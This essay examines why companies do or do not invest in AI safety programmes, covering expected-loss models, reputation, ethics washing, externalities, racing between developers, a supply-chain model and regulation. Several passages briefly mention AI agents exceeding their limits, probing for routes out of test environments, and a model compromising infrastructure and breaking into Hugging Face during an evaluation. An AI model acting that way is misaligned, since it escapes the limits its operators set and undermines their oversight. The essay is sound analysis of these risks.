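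(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

The net benefit of spending on protection is largest when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Beyond that point, each extra dollar saves the company less than a dollar.

Suppose a company expects to lose $2 million a year to agent failures, and that spending *z* million dollars lowers this to 2/(1 + 5*z*) million. Its total cost is *z* + 2/(1 + 5*z*) million. Setting the derivative to zero gives 10/(1 + 5*z*)² = 1, so 1 + 5*z* = √10 ≈ 3.16 and *z* ≈ 0.43. The company minimizes its total cost by spending about $0.43 million, which leaves an expected loss of about $0.63 million.

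| Spending ($m) | Remaining expected loss ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The first $200,000 halves the expected loss. Raising spending from $430,000 to $1 million costs another $570,000 but saves only about $300,000. A company that follows the model therefore knowingly accepts some failures.

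If an insurance policy covers 80% of any loss and the premium doesn't depend on the company's controls, the company's own expected loss starts at $0.4 million. The same calculation then gives a best spend of only about $83,000. Cheap insurance without inspections would therefore lead the company to spend less on its safety programme.

In the example, the best amount to spend is 22% of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of the function *S*, the best amount never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of that loss. For an expected loss of $2 million, the ceiling is about $0.74 million. Yuliy Baryshnikov proved in 2012 that the ceiling holds more generally, as long as no dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

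The number comes from the borderline case, in which every dollar removes the same share of the remaining expected loss. After spending *z*, the expected loss is *vL* × *e*^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend is ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of *vL*, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, with *x* = *kvL*, which peaks at 1/*e* when *x* = *e*.

Some controls on agents don't meet the condition. Closing nine of ten routes out of a test environment may achieve little if the agents keep looking until they find the tenth. Suppose $1.5 million of work would remove the $2 million expected loss, but anything less would leave it unchanged. The company should then spend the full $1.5 million, or 75% of the expected loss.

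The model also assumes that the company is neutral towards risk, so a 1% chance of losing $200 million is no worse than a certain loss of $2 million. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $200 million will consider the 1% chance worse. Fear in this sense can be rational, and it can justify spending well above 37%.

### Losses that nobody can estimate

To use the model, a company needs to know how likely a failure is, what it would cost and how much each control would help. For frequent small failures, it can learn this from its own records. An organisation with 54 incidents a year can add up the hours its staff spent on corrections and check whether the total falls after it installs a new control.

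Rare failures leave no such record. For the same $200 million failure and the same formula for the effect of spending, a yearly probability of 1% gives an expected loss of $2 million and a best spend of $0.43 million. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is $0.2 million and the company should spend nothing. If it is 5%, the expected loss is $10 million and the best spend is about $1.2 million.

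It will be a long time before companies can tell from experience which of these is right. If the yearly probability of the failure is 0.1%, a company has about a 99% chance of avoiding it for ten years. The chance is about 90% if the yearly probability is 1%, and still about 60% if it is 5%. Ten years without the failure are therefore weak evidence that the company was safe, although a finance director looking for savings may well treat them as proof. Records from other companies would help, but models and the permissions companies give them change so fast that data from a few years ago may reflect a different risk.

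Many companies can't measure even the failures they have had. The News International reports that only 49% of the UK chief information officers in the Dataiku survey could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done, and 68% said it would take more than 24 hours to detect a malicious AI. Without an audit trail, a company may find missing records and never learn whether an agent, an employee or an intruder deleted them.

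The effect of controls is sometimes easier to measure than the probability of a disaster. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises the infrastructure around it during the same kind of cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This suggests that fairly ordinary safeguards can greatly reduce such behaviour, although a result from one kind of test may not apply in a bank or hospital.

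When companies lack the numbers, they tend to rely on a frightening example instead. A board that has just read about the Hugging Face break-in may spend too much on preventing an identical one and too little on duller failures, such as wrong payments. If no further headlines follow, it may cut the budget a year later even though the risk hasn't changed.

### Safety programmes or slower adoption

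A company that fears its AI agents will exceed their limits can use fewer agents or give them less to do, which costs nothing upfront, instead of building a safety programme. Evidence that companies are cautious is therefore not enough to show that fear leads them to set up these programmes.

Companies are cautious about deploying AI. In a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers, 85% said that gaps in traceability or explainability had delayed AI projects or stopped them from going live, according to Dataiku. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* reports that, in a separate Dataiku survey of 900 chief executives, confidence in deploying agents at scale had fallen from 41% to 31%.

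But a delay can be part of a safety programme, as when a risk review holds back an agent until engineers have built an audit trail. A company whose project is stalled because nobody wants to approve it is being cautious, but it has no programme. Both companies would report a delayed deployment in a survey.

The queue seems to be common. Daher and colleagues found that 40% of companies in the HFS survey had no formal training or guidelines for work between people and agents, and 28% said that several departments had fragmented or competing responsibility for agents. Failures don't always lead to a programme either. Mills cites a study by the standards body BSI in which three in four businesses had had an AI failure in the past year, while fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. If both figures refer to the same businesses, at least a quarter had had a failure and still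 had no such process.

Caution alone may still prevent some harm. Decision Marketing's *UK data chiefs ‘most trusting and least cautious’ over AI* reports an earlier Dataiku survey in which 43% of data leaders at large UK companies said they had delayed or blocked an agent in the past year. That was the lowest share of any country, compared with 58% in the United States. In the 2026 survey, the UK had a far higher rate of rogue agents than the world average, as we would expect if delays prevent failures. However, the two surveys questioned different kinds of executives, and UK companies may have been running more agents.

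Overall, companies have kept adopting agents despite their fears. The technology executives in IBM's survey expected to have 38% more agents by 2027, although 77% said adoption was already outpacing their ability to govern it. In a survey of more than 800 business decision makers who run agents, 88% believed that agents introduce new types of risk that existing controls weren't designed for, but deployment kept accelerating, according to a release carried by AAP.

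Companies have mostly resolved this tension by requiring human approval. HFS Research found that nearly 80% of companies still ran agents in assisted or supervised modes, with humans approving key decisions, while they expected spending on agents to rise by 38% over the year. Human approval limits what agents can do, and a company that fears its agents can introduce it quickly.

Having employees approve every action becomes expensive as the number of agents grows. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes two minutes, checking them all takes 400 minutes, most of one employee's working day. A company with 50 such agents would need about 50 people to check their actions, and those people would probably start approving actions without reading them. The company then has to give up most of the agents or pay for testing, access limits and automatic monitoring. Fear of agents exceeding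 their limits explains why the company wants some control, but its decision to build a full programme probably also depends on how much it expects to earn from the agents.

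## The case that companies are protecting their reputation

Some AI failures save the company money. Suppose the invented insurer's agent pays customers in poorer neighbourhoods 5% less than it pays other customers for the same damage. No records disappear and no payment exceeds the cap, so the accounts look slightly better. Apart from any action by the regulator, the insurer loses only if people find out and hold it against the company.

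### From an incident to lost business

For reputation to discipline a company, outsiders have to learn of an incident and trace it to the company. Customers, investors or possible recruits then have to respond, for example by switching to a competitor. The expected loss from an incident is

*P*(public) × *P*(traced) × *P*(response) × *L*

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened, and *L* is what the response costs the company. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the press reports the unfair payments, an 80% chance that the reports identify the insurer, and a 40% chance that enough customers then leave to cost it $10 million. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $960,000.

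The insurer could halve this loss by halving either the chance of unfair payments or the chance that the press finds out about them, because the two probabilities multiply. Concern for reputation is therefore a reason to hide failures as well as to prevent them, and hiding them may be cheaper.

Companies rarely publicise their own failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents from public databases to the involved companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The databases rely on media coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies, so a regional insurer's unfair payments may never appear in them.

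Incidents are hardest to trace to a company when someone has misused an AI system. Of the 9,001 incidents in the full collection, 3,828 involve malicious actors or misuse, and for 1,706 of these, Allmendinger and colleagues could find no named company that had provided or deployed the AI. For example, the victim of a phone scam that used a cloned voice has no easy way to learn which company made the software.

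Even people who know which company harmed them may be unable to respond. Allmendinger and colleagues describe how independent media outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic in November 2024 after Google changed its search algorithms. The outlets could hardly punish Google by leaving its search results, since they would have lost the visitors Google still sent them.

Skilled employees have more leverage because they are expensive to replace. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of AI principles.

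An accident in October 2023 damaged both the reputation and the business of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Another car threw a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report. Its attempt to protect its reputation had made the damage worse, though much of the loss came from the suspended permits rather than from customers losing trust in the company.

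### What companies tell investors

*AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500*, by the US business research group The Conference Board, examined the annual reports of the largest listed American companies. It found that the share reporting AI-related risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. A later release from the group, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, puts the figure at 83%.

Reputational risk was the AI risk companies cited most often in the 2025 study. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, 38% of companies cited it, compared with 20% for cybersecurity. But the category is broad. Morrison (2025) points out in *S&P 500 AI-Related Risk Factor Disclosure* that it consists mostly of risks from consumer-facing AI and from implementing and adopting the technology. It would include a retailer's fear that the failure of an expensive AI project would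 hurt its reputation, although a safety programme might do little to help with that.

Companies also have legal reasons to list risks. US law gives forward-looking statements some protection from shareholder lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings. Warnings may also soften the market's reaction to AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that share prices react less when the company had already disclosed the risk. They also cite a precedent from 2011, when SEC guidance led companies to disclose cybersecurity risks regardless of how exposed they were.

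Companies seldom revise these warnings after an AI failure, as they presumably would if they wrote them out of close attention to such failures. Among 845 incidents where the company had disclosed that kind of risk both before and after the event, 45% led to no change in the relevant passage and 44% led to changes that added nothing about that kind of risk. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for 307 incidents in the filings that companies made over the following twelve months. The filings specifically mentioned only four. For 278 incidents, they contained general language about AI risk, but that language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases.

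The few incidents that companies did discuss in detail mostly had financial or legal consequences. They included Zillow's home-buying losses, with a reported impact of about $304 million, and the Cruise accident, at about $478 million. The filings are good evidence that companies worry about what AI could cost them, but weaker evidence that concern for their reputation in particular drives spending on safety.

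### What executives say they gain

Executives mention reputation more directly in surveys. In the 2025 survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value, they most often said that their investment in AI ethics had increased trust (61%), strengthened their company's reputation (57%) and reduced reputational risk (54%). The largest group of companies in the survey invested mainly for their brand and treated ethics as a way to stand out from competitors.

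Executives reported the benefits their companies had already obtained, so the percentages don't show why the companies set up their programmes. The executives could also have believed that their companies' reputations had improved without having measured the change.

One of IBM's case studies describes how concern for reputation can change a product. At a global financial services firm, a team reviewed an algorithm used in setting loan prices and asked whether each of its 165 inputs could plausibly affect a person's ability to repay. The team removed three inputs that failed this test. The firm's senior leader for AI governance called reputational risk a key factor in justifying the return on such work. It also gave him a business argument for not crossing what he called the "creepy line", where a company does something legal and profitable that still feels wrong.

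### Share prices after an incident

If reputation matters financially, a company's share price should fall when its AI harms people. Researchers look for such falls with an event study. They use earlier data to estimate how a share's daily return, *R*, usually follows the market's return, *R*ₘ. The abnormal return on a given day is then

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ)

where *α* and *β* are the estimated constants. If *α* is zero, *β* is 1.2 and the market falls by 1%, the share should fall by 1.2%. If it falls by 4%, the abnormal return is −2.8%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative effect.

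Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, applied this method to 31 large fines under the European Union's data protection law between 2020 and 2022. They examined the eleven trading days around each fine and found statistically significant losses in only three cases: Google (about 9%), Equifax (11%) and Amazon (13%). They concluded that investors don't punish such conduct, and that companies can pay the fine and carry on.

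The method is too imprecise to support that conclusion. Share prices vary so much over eleven days that a typical company in the sample would have had to lose about 12% of its value for the result to be statistically significant. The 31 estimates average a loss of about 2.1%, which is close to the 1–2% that the researchers report as usual after corporate misconduct but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

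The large losses are hard to interpret too. Amazon was worth more than $1.5 trillion, so a 13% fall amounts to about $200 billion, more than 200 times its €746 million fine. Other news probably explains most of the fall. Some of the fines, including British Airways', followed ordinary data breaches, although the researchers describe the fines as penalties for unethical AI.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a far larger effect. The five firms studied had an average abnormal loss of 21%, while the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five firms, one extreme loss could produce that average. It would be 21% if four firms had lost 5% each and the fifth had lost 85%.

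Research on cyber incidents, which draws on more cases, gives reason to distrust dramatic results. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Marechal, Celeny and colleagues examined incidents from 2012 to 2022. They found no significant effect across the market after correcting for the tendency of share prices to move together and to become more volatile around an incident.

One company's AI news can also move other companies' share prices, which makes it harder to measure the effect of a company's own news. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), written by the consulting firm Brattle for lawyers working on shareholder lawsuits, describes how shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic announced a tool for legal work. If one of those publishers had disclosed an AI failure the same week, someone using an event study could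 have wrongly attributed the fall to that failure.

A fall in a company's share price would reflect the fines, lawsuits and repair costs investors expect, as well as damage to its reputation. To estimate the loss of trust, researchers would have to subtract those expected direct costs from the fall in the company's value.

### What buyers will pay

A company could also profit from a good reputation if customers paid more for safer AI. In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022), Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert tested two related qualities, explainability and energy use. They asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose repeatedly between imaginary AI assistants that differed in price and other features. Respondents valued an assistant that explained itself, but a small increase in price cancelled the advantage. They hardly cared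 how much energy the assistant used.

People may say in a survey that they would pay for something and then buy the cheaper product. Janice Tsai and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011) by having participants make real purchases. When search results clearly showed how well each shop protected privacy, participants paid about 60 cents more, on goods costing about $15, to buy from a shop that protected it better.

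That is a premium of about 4%, and it depended on a rating that shoppers could see and understand. Neither experiment tested protection from physical or financial harm, for which people might pay more. But customers choosing between two home insurers have no comparable rating of the insurers' claims agents. A company that buys AI for its own use can demand test results, so a reputation for safety probably benefits developers that sell to large businesses more than those that sell to the public.

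### Programmes for show

A company that cares only about its reputation has a reason to spend on what outsiders can see. Suppose a set of published principles costs the invented insurer $50,000 and reassures its customers, while thorough testing of all its AI systems costs $2 million a year and no customer sees it. Testing would protect the insurer's reputation only by preventing incidents like the unfair payments, each with an expected reputational cost of $960,000. Preventing two of these a year would save $1.92 million, which is less than the testing costs, so an insurer that cared only about its reputation would publish the principles and skip the tests.

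The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this behaviour in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt offices, procedures and job titles because society regards them as marks of a well-run organisation. These bring legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they improve the work. Following the formal rules closely can get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the formal structure but let everyday practice continue as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Organisations also avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap between structure and practice.

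Meyer and Rowan noted that formal procedures are useful after a failure because managers can use them to show that they acted prudently. An AI risk committee could serve the same purpose for a company under investigation, even if the committee had never stopped a project.

Ethics washing is a more deliberate version, in which a company uses ethics or safety work mainly to look good. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They found that ethics work had to fit what the companies already believed, including that technical problems have technical solutions and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. According to the review by Deng and colleagues, some practitioners were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for harmful biases.

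The same review cites Metcalf and colleagues and a 2024 study by Mittal and colleagues for cases in which organisations adopted fairness or transparency tools primarily for public relations. Another 2024 study, by Hadley and colleagues, found that some companies followed ethical practices only where these suited their business. In regulated fields such as finance and hiring, some organisations formally required fairness testing but assigned nobody with the expertise to do it.

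A larger sample shows a similar gap. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reports on 1,000 companies studied by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Of those with an AI strategy, 76% reported oversight by management, but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them. A policy that employees have never read is unlikely to affect their work. However, the figures partly depend on what companies chose to disclose, and some may share a policy with staff without mentioning it publicly.

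IBM's survey report likewise concludes that companies have concentrated on the visible parts of AI ethics. Stated principles were the most common practice, at 43%, while 30% of companies carried out impact assessments and 26% had placed ethics specialists in their business units. But the next most common practices were risk reviews (40%) and inventories of AI systems (37%). Customers rarely see either, so both should have been less common if companies cared only about appearances.

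Deng and colleagues found decoupling mainly in earlier interview studies, whereas more recent ones describe mandatory checklists, internal audits and committees with a role in product decisions. Practitioners still worry that such work becomes box-ticking when they lack the time and staff to do it properly.

### Promises that bind

Defenders of reputation as a motive can accept that many programmes start as public relations and still argue that a public promise gives other people something to use against the company. An engineer who objects to a launch can quote the published policy to her manager. A journalist has a better story when a company breaks its own rules, and a court or regulator can compare the promise with the company's conduct. An insurer that published principles to reassure its customers may then find it cheaper to run the tests than to skip them.

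Regulators have penalised companies for such gaps. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented misuse of user data to investors as a hypothetical risk when it knew the misuse had happened. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* observes that the SEC has since punished "AI washing", or misrepresenting the use of AI. In March 2024, for example, the investment adviser Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 over false claims that its AI used clients' data to choose investments.

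Delphia had exaggerated what its AI could do. The case of IntelliVision, a Californian company that sells facial recognition software, is a better test because it concerned a claim about responsible AI. The company advertised that its software had zero gender or racial bias. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for this. The company had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

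IntelliVision settled without paying a fine. The settlement bars it from misrepresenting how accurate its software is or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and requires it to back any such claim with reliable testing. Its marketing claims therefore led to a legal obligation, with possible penalties if the company breaches it. But the obligation covers only what IntelliVision says, so the company can comply either by testing its software for bias or by no longer mentioning the subject.

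The FTC also had an unusually easy claim to check, because "zero bias" is either true or false. US courts often dismiss statements as vague as "we are committed to responsible AI" as puffery, meaning talk that no reasonable investor or customer would rely on. A company that wants the reputation without the obligation can therefore word its principles vaguely, and enforcement against specific claims gives its lawyers a reason to recommend this.

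A company can also withdraw a promise. The principles that Google published after the Project Maven protests included a specific pledge not to build AI for weapons. Employees and reporters could quote that pledge for almost seven years, until Google removed it in February 2025.

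## The case that markets supply too little safety without outside rules

A company can drop its own safety pledge when the pledge becomes inconvenient, which it can't do with a law. That matters only if the law demands more than the company would do anyway. Expected returns, fear of losses and concern for reputation give companies reasons to provide some safety. People who favour regulation argue that these reasons aren't enough, because some of the harm falls on outsiders, buyers can't tell safer products from the rest, and a company that slows down loses to its rivals.

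### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller have little reason to consider it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The user pays the company for the image, and the harm falls on the person shown, who has no part in the transaction.

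Suppose a developer could block most such images with filters that cost $3 million a year. Without the filters, the images cause $10 million of harm, of which the developer pays $1 million in lawsuits. A developer that counts only its own costs will leave the filters out, which saves it $2 million but leaves society as a whole $7 million worse off. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have the least incentive to prevent harm that is spread across many people, appears late or is hard to trace.

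Courts could close this gap without any safety regulation by making the developer pay the full $10 million. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, examines when this works. Liability leaves companies to find the cheapest precaution, which is an advantage because they usually know more about their own products than regulators do. AI developers, for example, know what data they trained on and what problems their internal tests found, and they disclose little of this.

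Shavell pointed out that liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm when it can't pay for the damage or is unlikely to be sued. A developer worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay at most 5% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to consider the other 95%. Lawsuits are also harder to win when responsibility is spread across the developer, the company that built the application, the deployer and the user. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate.

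### Products that look equally safe

Buyers could still reward safety that protects the buyers themselves if they could recognise it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that buyers can't, and that AI has become what the economist George Akerlof in 1970 called a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car.

Suppose a safe AI tool is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $75 to make, while an unsafe one is worth $60 and costs $50. Buyers can't tell them apart. If half the tools on sale are safe, buyers will pay the average value, $80. The maker of a safe tool then earns $5 and the maker of an unsafe one earns $30, so some makers drop their safety work. Once fewer than 37.5% of the tools are safe, the price falls below $75 and the remaining makers of safe tools lose money. In the end, buyers can get only unsafe tools at $60, although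 they would have paid up to $100 for a tool they knew was safe.

Even professional investors struggle to assess AI risks. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

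Publishing more information may not help an honest company. If it documents the weaknesses of its system, it shows regulators, competitors and people who might sue it where to look for problems. A competitor that says little avoids this risk, and buyers have no way to check either company's account.

As a remedy, Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification of AI systems in use, with several tiers and evidence of both benefits and avoided harm. Their precedent is SOC 2, an audit standard for how service companies protect customer data. No law requires it, but it spread through supply chains as large customers began to insist on it when choosing suppliers. Governments are starting to take an interest too. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems.

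One objection to certification is that companies lack the measurements a certifier would need. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could standardise and check. They accept a second objection, that buyers may care more about price and speed than about a certificate, and conclude that certification will matter only if purchasing departments, insurers and investors use it in their decisions.

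The certifier's own incentives are a further problem. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Websites paid TRUSTe for the seal, and the least trustworthy sites had the most to gain from it. In 2014, TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle a Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

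Even a good safety certificate would do little to protect people who don't use the product. Someone who wants to make sexual images of a neighbour would avoid image generators that have the certificate.

### Losing to a faster rival

Suppose two developers have each finished a model and can either release it now or test it for another three months. If both test, they have fewer accidents and keep more of the public's trust. If only one tests, it loses customers to the other. The table gives one company's profit in billions of dollars, and the rival faces the same choice.

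| Invented profits ($bn) | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | 2 |
| Company releases now | 14 | 6 |

Each company earns $4 billion more by releasing now than by testing first, whatever its rival does. So both release and earn $6 billion each, although they would have earned $10 billion each if both had tested. A fine of more than $4 billion for releasing an untested model would lead both to test and make both better off, so a company might sincerely ask for a rule that it wouldn't follow alone.

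Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure and report that governments face it too. A country that considers AI economically and strategically important may hesitate to slow its own developers if it thinks other countries won't slow theirs. In the example, a fine that applies to only one of the two companies would make that company test, and its profit would fall from $6 billion to $2 billion.

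The argument that racing reduces safety is weaker when the damage from a rushed release falls mainly on the company that rushed rather than on others. If releasing early also exposed each company to an expected loss of $5 billion from accidents, both would test without any rule. Developers sometimes slow down on their own, as OpenAI did when it held back training after its models broke into Hugging Face.

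### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

These arguments imply that markets supply too little safety, but not how large the shortfall is or which companies it affects. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) worked this out for a market in which one developer, the provider, rents its model to *m* competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money through fines or a damaged reputation, while the provider pays nothing directly.

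The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model, measured as a number of training examples, *n*.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each deployer chooses how many safety examples of its own, *k*, to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

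*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets the cost of accidents. The exponent *β* measures how quickly training reduces the cost of accidents. If *β* is 1, doubling the total in the brackets halves that cost. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general examples transfer to a deployer's particular business. If *ρ* is 0.5, 100 examples from the provider are worth 10 of the deployer's own. One unit of *n* represents the safety the model has before any extra training. Gordon and Loeb used a cost function of the same form for security breaches.

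Each deployer adds examples until the last one costs as much as it saves. This gives it a target for the total in the brackets, and it makes up whatever the provider hasn't supplied. Tsoy compares this target with the level that would maximise the joint profit of the provider and all the deployers. The deployers' target is higher by a factor of

[(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*)]^(1/(1 + *β*))

where *γ* measures how similar the deployers' products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five deployers, *γ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, the factor is √(3.5/1.5), or about 1.53. The deployers aim for 53% more safety training than the industry would choose if it acted as one company.

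To see why, suppose better training saves one deployer $1 on the units it already sells. Tsoy's formulas then give these effects:

| Who is affected | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| The deployer that saved $1 | +$1.17 |
| Its four rivals together | −$0.67 |
| The industry as a whole | +$0.50 |
| Customers | +$0.75 |
| Industry and customers together | +$1.25 |

The deployer gains more than $1 for each dollar it saves because its lower costs let it take customers from its rivals. It invests as if each dollar saved were worth $1.17, whereas an industry acting as one company would count only $0.50. Competition helps safety here because each deployer ignores its rivals' losses.

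The extra training is excessive only from the industry's point of view. Customers gain from lower prices, and once we count that gain, the best level is about 3.5% above what the deployers choose. None of these figures includes harm that the deployers don't pay for. Tsoy adds harm to customers in an appendix, and the same term would work for harm to outsiders. If accidents hurt other people as much as they cost the deployer, and training reduces both in proportion, the $1.25 becomes $2.25, and the deployers reach only about 72% of the best level.

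Bargaining makes the provider invest too little in safety, because it negotiates fees after it has paid for safety training and can't get the money back. The fee depends on how much the deployers gain from the model and on the provider's bargaining power. If that power is 0.5, the two sides split the gain equally, and the provider receives half the benefit of an extra training example despite bearing its whole cost.

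Charging by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, makes this worse. A per-token fee raises the deployer's cost for every unit it sells and drives some of its customers to rivals, so each $1 of fees reduces the deployer's profit by $1.17. The provider can then collect only about 43 cents of each dollar of benefit, compared with 50 cents under a flat subscription. Tsoy's formulas raise these fractions to the power 1/(1 − *ρ*) to get the provider's investment as a share of the industry optimum. With *ρ* = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the provider invests about 18% of the optimum under per-token fees and 25% under subscriptions.

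These percentages apply when the deployers also invest, making up for what the provider leaves out. The finished products are then no less safe, but it is wasteful for five companies each to pay for training that the provider could have done once. The provider's choice affects the products' safety only when the provider invests so much that the deployers add nothing.

This affects where a rule should apply. A minimum safety level for the provider makes the finished products safer only once it exceeds the deployers' target, although a moderate minimum can still save money. A minimum for the finished product works as soon as it exceeds that target. Either rule, if too strict, may lead companies to abandon the technology. Dividing existing liability between the provider and the deployers changes nothing, because the provider passes on its share through higher fees.

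Other economic models give less reassuring results. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak rules that apply only to the companies adapting an AI model can make it less safe. Tsoy attributes the difference to that paper using a simpler cost function and not directly modelling competition among deployers.

Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers frequent, less serious errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and it assumes that safety training costs money but takes no time, so companies don't race to release. The model therefore gives some reason to think competition can work fairly well for a travel agency's chatbot, but it doesn't show whether competition works for an AI system that could help someone build a biological weapon.

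### Evidence that rules lead to programmes

Even if markets supply too little safety, rules might not make companies supply more. The review of 161 studies by Deng and colleagues contains the most evidence on whether they do. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers didn't see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. They did raise privacy as a concern, because of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a similar law in California. In four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, privacy always came first, while the order of the other values varied.

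Practitioners in Europe were also consistently more aware of responsible AI, and often traced this to EU law. But Europe and the United States differ in more than law, and one of the studies credits Germany's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how companies are run. Australian practitioners attributed their awareness to their government's AI ethics principles, which are voluntary.

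Companies often act before a law takes effect. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation led companies to write internal policies, create specialist jobs and set aside money before anyone was enforcing rules. This is fairly good evidence that rules help start programmes, although companies facing new laws often faced client demands at the same time.

### The postponed EU duties

The EU's AI Act was due to impose its main duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The news site Forkast reported that the deadline for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028, while those for transparency duties and general-purpose models stayed the same.

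A company building its programme only to meet the deadline would be expected to have slowed down, but there is little evidence yet on whether companies did. Two years earlier, in a September 2024 survey of 500 AI decision-makers by Deloitte Legal Germany, cited by Forkast, 53.8% had taken no measures to comply. The approaching law had evidently prompted some companies to act.

After the postponement, the business ethics firm Ethisphere published a comparison of 134 organisations. It found that ethics and compliance teams, who would normally check everyone else's AI, were adopting AI faster than they could document or monitor it. This suggests that companies needed the extra time, but it doesn't show that they were using it.

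Pressure from customers may have kept some programmes going. In *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, Sharma predicted that business customers would keep asking suppliers for evidence about their AI whatever happened to the legal timetable. Sharma, who founded a company in the field, made this forecast before the EU had formally adopted the amendment. If the forecast is right, a law can change behaviour through purchasing contracts before anyone enforces it.

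Researchers could test this by comparing work on the postponed duties with work on the transparency duties. Work on the postponed duties should have slowed if deadlines drive programmes, but continued if customers do. Work on the transparency duties should have continued in either case.

### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls for such a purpose, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented.

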